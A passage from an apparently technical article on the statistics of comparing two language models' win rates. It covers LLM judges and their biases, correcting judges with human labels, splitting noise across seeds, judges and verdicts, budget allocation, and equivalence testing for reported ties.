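This method's weakness is its low precision. It divides by a number smaller than 1, which magnifies any error in the estimated accuracy rates. With 200 human labels, split evenly between the two models' wins, the 54.5% estimate would have an uncertainty of about ±11 points, however many verdicts the judge gave. Reducing that to ±3 points would take about 2,500 human labels, while people could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 1,070 pairs. Near an even split, the method is more precise than human labels alone only if the judge's accuracy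 is above about 85%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, but the 95% intervals extended 9 to 13 points on either side. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the method worthwhile.

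The accuracy-rate method has an advantage when the human labels come from an earlier dataset, because it needs only the judge's error rates to stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can give a biased answer if A's win rate was different in that dataset. However, if answer length influences the judge, its error rates depend on which model writes longer answers, so rates measured on one pair of models may not apply to another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for short and long answers, which would require more labels.

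### One set of votes, five judges

Han and Kim tested how much the choice of judge matters by having five language models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that people had already voted on. The comparisons covered nine models in 33 pairings. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and Han and Kim recorded a tie when its two verdicts conflicted. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that the ranking of the nine models would stay nearly the same from judge to judge.

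The table shows how well each judge's ranking matched the one from human votes. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The last column counts how many of the 23 pairs of models with a human margin of at least 10 points were ones where the judge did not reliably recover the human preference with up to 100 verdicts.

| Judge | Rank correlation with human votes | Tied verdicts | Pairs not recovered, of 23 |
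| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 14.9% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 17.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 13.3% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 11.6% | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 22.1% | 16 |

Three of the five judges therefore failed on 26% to 70% of these pairs, even though a ten-point margin is large compared with the ones that matter here. Where a judge failed, its win rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it. More verdicts would have been cheap, since all the judging cost about $157, but they would not have corrected a win rate on the wrong side. Tie rates were also a poor guide to a judge's quality, because Opus 5.5 had the fewest ties and still failed on eight pairs.

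The two judges that did best were small, inexpensive models. Each reliably recovered the human preference on 22 of the 23 model pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair, whereas eight of the pairs needed at least 50 human votes. GPT-6 Luna may have done badly because it ran with reasoning turned off, but Han and Kim cannot separate the effect of that setting from the model's quality.

Researchers without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. In this study, the check helped only when one of the judges was poor. Luna found a significant preference on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven, no better than chance. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, but reduced coverage to 35% of the pairs. Checking Haiku against Flash-Lite changed nothing, because both were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one.

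All these comparisons depend on a single human vote for each pair of answers. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner in 2,351 comparisons, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have chosen an answer most people would consider worse, which would lead every good judge to disagree with them. Han and Kim cannot tell these explanations apart. But the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about a pair of models, which suggests that unusual votes explain much of the disagreement.

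Han and Kim also describe an analysis that the Chatbot Arena team published on 30 September 2026, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons. Most of the models favoured their own answers and those of closely related models. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The same problem applies here, because individual voters often disagree with each other. Yagubyan cites 66% human agreement on Chatbot Arena.

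### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel of judges is more reliable than a single judge to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Lee's formula for correlated verdicts applies to judges too. If every two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, then k judges count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges count as 1.8 independent judges, and a panel of any size counts as fewer than two.

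Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated nine judges' errors were on about 1,000 questions with known answers. Each question asked how two sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

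Errors may be correlated differently for preferences, which often have no answer key. But Han and Kim's results also show how much bias can remain after averaging. They measured how much more each judge favoured a company's models than human voters did. The last row of the table averages these figures, in points of win rate.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
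| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
| Average of five | +4.1 | +6.8 | +2.7 | −12.2 | −12.0 |

The judges disagreed about Anthropic's models, so averaging their ratings cancels most of that bias. But all five rated Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than voters did, so averaging still leaves a gap of about 12 points. Two models trained from the same starting point would probably differ much less in style than models from different companies, so the bias between them should be smaller, but a three-point bias would be enough to hide a three-point preference. In the study, a majority vote of the five judges produced a rank correlation of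 0.78, below the 0.89 of the two best judges.

Arawjo found that a panel can also create a false difference in real data. Six models from different providers scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. The panel's average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained human raters' scores did not (p = 0.47), and the human averages for the four topics were within 0.09 points of each other on a five-point scale. The panel's agreement with a sample of the human ratings was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial. Correcting the panel's scores with 30 human-rated essays per topic removed the false difference.

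Giving better judges more weight is another option. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k a sensitivity, γ_k:

P(judge k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ_k(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' quality scores. A judge with a high γ_k detects small differences, and one with a γ_k near zero picks almost at random. When Xu and colleagues simulated rankings of many models and treated all judges as equally good, more data made the confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. Estimating each judge's sensitivity fixed this in the simulations and also made the intervals shorter.

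The method is less useful for two models that nearly tie. If s_A and s_B are almost equal, every judge's win rate is close to 50%, and it is hard to tell from these data which judges are sensitive. Researchers would have to learn that from other comparisons. The method also assumes that all judges agree on which answer is better and differ only in how well they can detect it. If they all favour longer answers, that bias becomes part of the quality scores.

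### When judges apply different standards

The calculations so far assume that each pair has a better answer and that a judge who picks the other one has made a mistake. But for many prompts, people want different things. Suppose that on every prompt, 55% of readers prefer A's answer, and a judge always sides with the majority. A wins every comparison, even though the judge agrees with individual readers only 55% of the time. The formula for random mistakes would predict a much smaller margin from that level of agreement. A similar effect may explain why Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than human voters to find the same preferences.

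Repeated verdicts help distinguish different standards from random mistakes. Han and Kim had each judge evaluate about 500 comparisons three times, and the verdict was the same all three times in 81% to 100% of them, depending on the judge, so most of the disagreement between judges was stable. That disagreement could come from a fixed bias, such as a preference for long answers that no user shares, or from reasonable differences in standards. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with voters less than the two small judges did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but their data cannot test this.

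If the standards really differ, the true preference depends on how much weight each group of judges gets, just as it can depend on the mix of coding and fiction prompts. Suppose specialists prefer model A 56% of the time and casual readers prefer it 46% of the time. The overall win rate is 51% if the groups count equally and 50% if casual readers get 60% of the weight. More data would not show which weighting is right. Using human labels doesn't avoid this choice, because both corrections move the estimate towards the preferences of whoever provided the labels.

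A developer must decide whose preferences matter before collecting labels. For a medical assistant, doctors' views on accuracy might count more than patients' views on tone, and a result near 50% from a mixed group of raters would be of little use. Reporting a separate win rate for each group requires more verdicts, but it lets other developers weight the groups to suit their own users.

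## Where should extra evaluation effort go?

A team that has measured a win rate near 50% can pay for more prompts, judges or training runs. Each reduces a different part of the error, so the best choice depends on how large each part is and how much it costs to reduce.

### One formula for three kinds of noise

The earlier formula for the noise from seeds and verdicts needs only one more term to include judges. With K pairs of models, J judges and n verdicts in total, spread evenly, and with independent random effects, the formula is

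variance of the measured win rate = σ_s²/K + σ_j²/J + σ_v²/n

σ_j is the standard deviation of the win rate across judges. As before, σ_s is the seed standard deviation and σ_v is the standard deviation of a single verdict, which is about 50 percentage points near an even split.

Suppose the true win rate is 53%, σ_s is three points, σ_j is two points and no verdicts are tied. With one pair, one judge and 500 verdicts, the three terms are 9, 4 and 5 squared percentage points. They add up to 18, so the standard error is √18, or 4.2 points. The table shows what happens as the study grows.

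| Seed pairs | Judges | Total verdicts | Seed term | Judge term | Verdict term | Standard error | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 points | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 | 4 | 0.25 | 3.6 points | 13% |
| 8 | 4 | 4,000 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 points | 44% |
| 16 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 points | 64% |
| 32 | 16 | 8,000 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.9 points | 90% |

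Collecting twenty times as many verdicts barely improves the first study. Even with 32 training runs and eight judges, there is a one-in-three chance of missing the preference. Reaching 90% power requires doubling everything.

The table also overstates the benefit of using several judges, because it was calculated as if their errors were independent. With the correlation that Kohli measured, eight judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, and power in the fourth row falls to about 40%.

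### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers developed this way of splitting up error, called generalizability theory, for exams, where a pupil's mark depends partly on the choice of questions and graders. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to human and language-model graders of a Chinese exam, and traces it to a 1972 book by Cronbach and colleagues. Researchers first run a small study to estimate how much each source contributes to the error, then use the formula to predict the error of larger designs before running them.

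Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, adapts the method to language models. If J judges each score a model's answers to P prompts R times, the error variance of its average score, relative to other models, is

σ_mp²/P + σ_mj²/J + σ_mpj²/(PJ) + σ_e²/(PJR)

The first term comes from models being unusually good on particular prompts, the second from judges favouring particular models, the third from particular combinations of model, prompt and judge, and the last from inconsistency between repeat calls. Adding prompts shrinks every term except the second.

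Anand estimated these terms from 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 MT-Bench prompts, the difference between two models' scores has to be 0.63 points to be significant. Using all 80 MT-Bench prompts lowers this only to 0.54. All 17 published improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found were smaller than that.

Anand also had four judges compare 12 models with GPT-4o-mini in pairs, and concluded that one judge is enough for pairwise comparisons. But those models' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, so almost any judge could rank them. The same data put σ_j at about 3.3 points, which is more than the two points assumed above. With 805 prompts and one judge, two models' win rates against GPT-4o-mini have to differ by 9.8 points to be significant. By Anand's formula, unlimited prompts would reduce this only to 9.2 points, while a second judge reduces it to 7.1. For models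 that nearly tie, one judge is therefore not enough. (The estimate rests on 11 models with complete data, and judges may disagree less about two models trained from the same starting point.)

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that ignoring these terms can make a confidence interval too narrow. Three language models judged 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons under five wordings of the instructions, and Messing checked how often an interval from one judge and one wording contained the average over all of them. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around one judge's results.

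In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between judges were the largest source of error, at 43.8% of the variance. That figure probably doesn't apply to comparisons of training signals. A strict judge lowers a benchmark score but is equally strict with both models in a comparison, so the strictness mostly cancels. Comparisons are affected mainly by judges favouring one of the models, and Messing's formula has no term for that.

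### The cheapest reduction first

Extra effort should go first where it removes the most variance per dollar, which may not be the largest source of noise. Suppose a pair of training runs costs $1,000, setting up and checking another language-model judge costs $50, and a verdict costs one cent. Starting from one pair, one judge and 500 verdicts, a second pair removes 4.5 squared points of variance for $1,000, a second judge removes 2 for $50, and another 500 verdicts remove 2.5 for $5. More verdicts are therefore by far the best purchase, even though training seeds contribute the most noise.

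By 10,000 verdicts, doubling the number costs $100 and removes only 0.125 squared points, so the next dollar should go to adding judges instead. Once there are four judges, the money is better spent on a second pair of models.

The same reasoning gives the best ratio of verdicts to seeds. One more pair lowers the seed term by about σ_s²/K², and one more verdict lowers the verdict term by about σ_v²/n². If a pair costs c_s and a verdict costs c_v, the best split is the one where a dollar buys the same reduction either way:

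σ_s²/(K²c_s) = σ_v²/(n²c_v)

Solving for the number of verdicts per pair gives

n/K = (σ_v/σ_s) × √(c_s/c_v)

The table uses a σ_s of three points, an assumed price of $0.01 per language model verdict, and a price of $0.67 per human verdict.

| Cost of a pair of training runs | Verdicts per pair at $0.01 | Verdicts per pair at $0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 5,270 | 640 |
| $100,000 | 52,700 | 6,440 |

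A team that trains small models and pays human judges should therefore collect about 640 verdicts per pair and spend the rest of its money on new pairs. This number doesn't depend on the budget or on the size of the preference. It grows with the square root of the training cost, so training runs that cost 100 times as much justify only ten times as many verdicts per pair.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives the same kind of rule for dividing a budget between a judge's cheap scores and more expensive labels that are treated as correct. At the best split, each source's share of the variance equals its share of the spending. In one case with 1,000 prompts, only 50 were labeled. The small number of labels caused about 90% of the uncertainty, and the best share of prompts to label was about 17%, not the 5% that were labeled.

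Messing's safety benchmark shows how quickly returns can fall. Moving from one judge and one wording to three of each lowered the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats of every call cost 120 times as much and lowered it by only another 5%.

### What each addition can reveal

The verdict term combines several sources of noise, and researchers can add data to some without adding to others.

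| Addition | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New prompts | Whether the result holds on similar requests | Luck in training or a judge's bias |
| New sampled answers | Whether a model got lucky on these prompts | Whether the prompts are typical |
| Repeat calls to one judge | How inconsistent the judge is | The judge's stable bias |
| New judges | Preferences peculiar to one judge | Biases that all the judges share |
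| Human labels | Biases that language-model judges share | Luck in training |
| New seeds | Luck in training | Errors common to all runs, such as those in shared preference labels |

Sampling more answers to the same prompts is a good substitute for adding prompts when the two models are close on every prompt. Wang separates the noise from sampling answers from the noise from choosing prompts, and more answers reduce only the first. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 60% on half the prompts and 40% on the other half. Differences between prompts then account for only 4% of a verdict's variance. Sampling five answers from each model on each of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts would give 4,025 verdicts and a standard error of 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.79 for 4,025 different prompts.

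Repeating the same prompts is a poor substitute for adding new ones if one model almost always wins on some prompts and loses on others. Messing found a similar problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where most of the variance came from differences between questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls first for new questions and then for new wordings.

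Extra calls are usually more useful on new prompts than on repeat comparisons of the same two answers, because repeats reduce only the noise from the judge's inconsistency. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of calls, one part of this noise is the same whether the calls go to new prompts or to repeats. Only new prompts reduce the noise from differences between prompts.

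Researchers who repeat calls to a judge should check that it generates a new answer each time. In Anand's study, the software that relayed the calls had stored earlier responses, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back identical, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes running the judge more times on the answers whose scores vary most, to limit the largest error on any single answer. This is useful for a team that needs a reliable score for every answer, but a few badly measured pairs hardly affect a win rate, because it is an average.

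A team can add judges without collecting more verdicts. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares three ways of using a panel: every judge scores each answer, a random judge scores it, or the judges take turns. Taking turns gave the lowest variance on both benchmarks. With five calls per prompt on MT-Bench, its variance was 27–40% lower than with random judges. A team with four judges and 4,000 verdicts should therefore give each judge a different quarter of the prompts for every pair of models. Having all four judge the same 1,000 prompts would leave more noise from the choice of prompts.

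Choosing pairs for human labeling at random is a safer default than choosing the pairs that the judge found hardest. Landesberg simulated sending more labels to prompts on which the judge's scores were close. Compared with random selection, this raised the variance by 20% when the budget covered a quarter of the prompts and doubled it when the budget covered half. An ideal choice would have cut the variance by 45–77%, but it required knowing in advance where the true outcomes varied most.

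### Adaptive and curated prompts

Researchers could also try to need fewer verdicts by concentrating on the prompts where the models differ. In a two-stage version studied by Lee, people first judge a few comparisons for each type of prompt. The researchers then keep the 10–30% of types with the largest margins and devote the remaining budget to those.

Lee proves that this cannot help much in the worst case, when the preference may be spread over all prompt types. Sampling each type in proportion to its frequency then does about as well as any other method. If the preference is concentrated in a few types, the two-stage method can detect it with fewer verdicts.

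Lee then replayed both methods on existing human votes. In Chatbot Arena, where Lee grouped the prompts into broad types such as language, the two-stage method did not raise power on average and sometimes lowered it. In MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models. The largest gain was 17.5 percentage points, but most pairs did not improve. Both averages are barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, so neither method would have found many of these preferences.

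Suppose there are ten equally common types of prompt, and A wins 60% of comparisons on one type and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 51%, which takes about 26,300 verdicts to detect. If researchers knew which type A was better on, 263 verdicts on that type would be enough. But Lee's minimum for screening ten types is about 23 verdicts each, and with so few, the right type would be among the best three only about half the time. Even when the method succeeds, it shows a preference only on the selected prompts, and a type that the researchers dropped might favour B.

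Curated benchmarks make this choice of prompts in advance. Lee found that prompt-level variance was about 1.5 times higher in Chatbot Arena than in MT-Bench, and argues that MT-Bench's fixed set of structured tasks produces larger margins and makes differences easier to detect. The evidence for this is mixed. When each prompt has one vote, as in Arena, the variance is ¼ − δ², so a larger margin automatically lowers it. In Lee's data, the median margin was slightly smaller in MT-Bench (28.5 points) than in Arena (32.1 points), although the two sets contain different pairs of models.

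Anand tried choosing prompts by how well they separated models in earlier tests. In a pilot with 15 systems, this increased the variance between systems by about two orders of magnitude. But prompts that separate strong models from weak ones may not separate two strong ones. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, differences between systems made up 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of the four prompt sets.

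A preference measured on curated prompts may not match the preference across all real use. If A wins 56% of comparisons on a set of coding problems, coding makes up a fifth of what users ask, and the models are equal elsewhere, A's overall win rate is only 51.2%. A developer who cares mainly about code can use the 56%, but anyone else has to weight each group of prompts by its share of real use, which loses much of the statistical power gained by curating.

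### Giving both models the same luck

A standard way to pick a language model's next token (a word or part of a word) is to add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and take the token with the highest total. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the two models being compared the same random numbers. Models that assign similar probabilities will then usually pick the same token, and neither gets a better answer only by luck.

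On benchmarks with right and wrong answers, this leaves the expected difference in accuracy unchanged and reduces its noise when the two models tend to be right on the same questions. Comparing Llama models with one and three billion parameters on computer science questions took 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The reduction was up to 75% for more similar models and close to zero for very different ones.

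Pairwise comparisons are more complicated. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and model A gives the good one 60% of the time and model B 50% of the time. The last column uses Kotawala's sample-size formula.

| Sampling | A wins | B wins | Tie | A's win rate | A's share of decisive verdicts | Comparisons for 90% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
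| Independent | 30% | 20% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 515 |
| Shared | 10% | 0% | 90% | 55% | 100% | 95 |

Sharing the random numbers makes the preference much easier to detect and leaves the win rate at 55%. But the share of decisive verdicts rises from 60% to 100%, so a study that drops ties would report a very different result. With more than two possible answers, even the win rate with ties counted as half can change, because it depends on which answers are compared with each other.

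Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example in which the change in sampling reverses the order of the best and worst of three models. They give no credit for ties when calculating win rates. If ties count as half-wins, the order is the same under both kinds of sampling.

They also tested a Llama model against five others, including a compressed version of itself, with GPT-4o as the judge. With independent sampling, the original and the compressed version had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3% and tied for first place. With shared sampling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original came first alone. Shared sampling may have revealed a small real difference. But it also increased the number of ties, and these win rates ignore ties, so part of the change could come from how results are counted.

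Two models trained from the same starting point on different signals are good candidates for this method, because they share a vocabulary and probably still assign similar probabilities. The method needs access to those probabilities but no extra computation. It reduces only the noise from sampling answers. In the earlier design with 16 pairs, eight judges and 4,000 verdicts, halving the verdict term would raise power from 64% to about 73%. The method may help less with long answers, because once the two texts differ, the models' next-token probabilities differ too.

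### Following up a tie

The steps below go roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Choose the smallest preference that would change the decision, and use the variance formula to see whether the study could have detected it. If nobody has measured σ_s and σ_j, try several plausible values. Fix the size of the follow-up at this point, because stopping at the first significant result causes extra false alarms.

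2. Reanalyse the existing verdicts. Use a standard error that allows for ties, and compare groups of prompts chosen in advance. If the judge saw each pair in only one order, collect the other order too. In Anand's pairwise test, a model won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first.

3. Collect verdicts on new prompts from the expected mix of use, with several judges taking turns, until the verdict term is small compared with the other two. Share the random numbers between the models if possible.

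4. Have people label a random sample of the pairs, and use the labels to correct the judges. If the corrected win rate is clearly above or below 50%, the judges' bias was hiding a difference between these two models.

5. Train a second model on each signal and run a same-signal comparison for both. This gives a first, rough estimate of σ_s.

6. Use that estimate and the cost ratio to decide how many more pairs to train. Give every run a new seed, and treat each pair of models as one observation in the analysis.

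Many teams will have to stop after the fourth step because they can't afford more training runs. They can still say which of the two finished models people prefer, which is enough to choose one for release. To make a claim about the signals, they should add a seed term, σ_s, from earlier runs of the same recipe, or show how the answer changes with σ_s. For example, with one pair of models, four judges with a σ_j of two points, and 4,000 verdicts, a measured 50% has an uncertainty of ±3.2 points if σ_s is one point and ±6.4 points if it is three.

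A team can also compare the signals on smaller models, where a dozen pairs of runs may take less compute than one large run. This estimates the preference at that size, but the preference may change as models grow. If the team is already training several models to test other settings, such as learning rate, it can use each signal in half of those runs. Every run then helps answer both questions without extra training, although differences between the settings may add noise.

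It may also help to measure something that varies less between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not run enough seeds to compare accuracy, so they measured changes in behaviour, such as the language in which a model reasons. The models from all three seeds reasoned almost entirely in Greek, although their accuracy varied. In a comparison of two training signals, the rate of invented facts or harmful answers might be similarly stable. A difference in either rate would show that the signals are not interchangeable, but it would not show which model's answers people prefer overall.

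## When may a tie be reported as no difference?

A team that follows all these steps may still measure a win rate near 50%. A significance test cannot then justify reporting that the two signals are equally good, because a non-significant result means only that the data would not be very surprising if there were no preference. The data might be no more surprising if the true win rate were 52%.

Researchers often take a non-significant result to mean that there is no effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76–85% of those discussing a non-significant finding did this. Language-model research has a similar problem. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory, performs as well as the original. None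 of the sources specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equal performance.

A high p-value is not good evidence of a tie either. If the measured win rate is 50.4% and the standard error is 0.8 points, the p-value is 0.62. If the standard error is 2.5 points, the p-value rises to 0.87, even though the study measures the true preference much less precisely.

### Two one-sided tests

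A large enough study can rule out any preference big enough to matter, although no study can show that a preference is exactly zero. To do this, researchers choose an equivalence margin, m, the largest preference they would still treat as no practical difference. They then test whether the true win rate lies between 50% − m and 50% + m.

The standard method comes from drug testing, where a manufacturer may need to show that the body absorbs a generic drug about as well as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, starts from the assumption that the two products differ by at least the margin, and requires the data to refute it. For a measured win rate p with standard error SE, both of these conditions must hold:

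(p − (½ − m)) / SE ≥ 1.645

((½ + m) − p) / SE ≥ 1.645

A tie may be reported as no difference within a margin m if two one-sided tests both reject. One test rules out a win rate of 50% − m or lower, and the other rules out 50% + m or higher. Each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, and using both requires no correction for multiple testing because the true win rate cannot be beyond both limits at once. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits gives the same answer.

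Schuirmann argued against an older rule, which declared two drugs equivalent if their difference was not significant and the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin. This rule can penalise a study for being precise. Suppose the margin is two points and the measured win rate is 51.2%. With 5,100 verdicts, the result is not significant and power is about 81%, so the rule declares equivalence. With 15,600 verdicts, the same win rate is significant, so the rule no longer declares equivalence.

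The two one-sided tests give the opposite answers to the old rule. The 90% interval is too wide to fit inside the margin in the smaller study (50.0% to 52.4%) but fits in the larger one (50.5% to 51.9%). In large studies, the old rule can also declare equivalence up to 20% of the time when the true difference equals the margin.

### Choosing the margin from the cost of a mistake

Schuirmann leaves the choice of margin to subject experts, not statisticians. For training signals, whoever knows the consequences of a wrong choice should set the margin.

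Suppose a developer needs 100,000 preference labels. At the prices in the RLAIF study, AI labels would save $61,000. If the developer estimates that each point of win rate lost would cost $30,000 in lost customers and extra work (an assumed figure), the switch pays off as long as the loss is less than

m = $61,000 / $30,000 per point ≈ 2 points

This developer only needs to know that AI feedback is no more than two points worse, so one of the two tests is enough. To claim that the signals are equally good, the developer would need both.

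Costs are often hard to estimate. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect reliably. That makes the test feasible, but it is a poor way to choose a training signal. A study of 500 verdicts would need a margin of about 7.4 points for 90% power, and a developer could lose a lot of quality within it.

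Recent papers on language models have justified their margins in other ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five points because its two groups of models differ by 30–48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. Both papers helpfully report results for other margins too, but a difference that is small compared with other differences can still matter.

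*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a margin of five points, the same size as the effect its test was meant to rule out. Passing the test is therefore compatible with a five-point effect, as the paper acknowledges. The test also used only three run-level averages per condition.

### How many verdicts equivalence takes

Suppose the true win rate is exactly 50%. To pass both tests, the measured rate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit. A normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.645 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, 10% of the time. For 90% of studies to pass, the margin therefore has to cover both distances:

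m = 1.645 SE + 1.645 SE = 3.29 SE

With no ties, the standard error is 1/(2√n), which gives

n = 2.71 / m²

| Equivalence margin | Verdicts for 90% power |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,082 |
| 3 points | 3,006 |
| 2 points | 6,764 |
| 1 point | 27,055 |

These numbers are about 3% higher than those needed to detect a preference of the same size. If a share t of verdicts are ties and the margin applies to all verdicts, researchers can multiply the numbers by 1 − t. But a small real preference raises the numbers quickly. With a true win rate of 51% and a two-point margin, the study needs about 21,400 verdicts, because the true rate is only one point from the limit.

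Singh's sample sizes are too small to give the stated power. In one example, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths questions, although exactly one of them was right on 17.7% of the questions. Singh calculates that 2,730 questions would give 80% power to show that the versions are equivalent within two points. But with that formula, each of the two tests has a 20% chance of failing, so the chance of passing both is only 60%. Lakens's formula divides the 20% between the tests, which raises the requirement to about 3,780 questions.

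Seed and judge noise also add to the standard error. For a two-point margin and 90% power, the total standard error can be at most 0.61 points. If the seed standard deviation is three points, meeting that limit takes at least 25 pairs of models, even with unlimited verdicts and perfect judges. If it is one point, three pairs could be enough.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), for example, tests different ways of routing inputs inside a language model. Two seeds of the same configuration differed by a statistically significant 0.013 in loss, a measure of prediction error. That difference is about two-thirds of the paper's strictest equivalence margin, 0.02.

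### Four results near 50%

An equivalence test and an ordinary significance test can each succeed or fail, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives an example of each, with a two-point margin.

| Win rate | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50.4% | 0.8 points | 49.1–51.7% | 48.8–52.0% | Equivalent |
| 50.4% | 2.5 points | 46.3–54.5% | 45.5–55.3% | Unresolved |
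| 51.5% | 0.5 points | 50.7–52.3% | 50.5–52.5% | A preference not shown to be negligible |
| 51.5% | 0.25 points | 51.1–51.9% | 51.0–52.0% | A real preference within the margin |

In the last row, judges do prefer one model slightly, but the preference is too small to change the decision.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of two models on a five-point scale, using an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed the equivalence test. However, the data are more consistent with a small difference than with none, and the models would have failed with a margin of 0.2.

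Unresolved results can still be useful. If 500 verdicts split evenly, the 90% interval runs from 46.3% to 53.7%. That rules out a five-point preference, which may be enough for a developer with high labelling costs.

### A Bayesian reading

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the preference is small. It starts with a prior, which describes how likely each win rate seemed before the study, and updates it with the verdicts. Researchers then add up the probability of the win rates inside a region of practical equivalence, here 48% to 52%.

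If the prior treats all win rates as equally likely, the probabilities for the four results, in the order of the table, are about 98%, 57%, 84% and 98%. The 57% shows how weak the unresolved result is more clearly than a label does. The 84% means that the preference in the third row is probably negligible.

The prior matters most when there are few verdicts. A team that expects very similar signals might use a prior centred on 50% with a standard deviation of one point, which puts 95% of the probability inside the region before anyone has judged a pair. Reporting the result under several priors would show how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

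### Is the margin arbitrary?

A Bayesian region also needs limits, and critics can object that researchers will choose the limits that give the answer they want. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of configurations were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, reply that the right margin depends on the context and the consequences of a decision, and that researchers who state and defend their choice let others challenge it. If researchers instead call every non-significant result a tie, the sample size determines the margin. With 500 verdicts, any measured preference below 4.4 points will count as a tie.

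The objection is stronger when researchers choose the margin after seeing the data. Readers who have the interval can protect themselves by applying their own margin. For a win rate of 50.4% with a standard error of 0.8 points, the 90% interval ends at 51.7%, so the result shows equivalence only for margins above about 1.7 points.

### How more testing can produce a false winner

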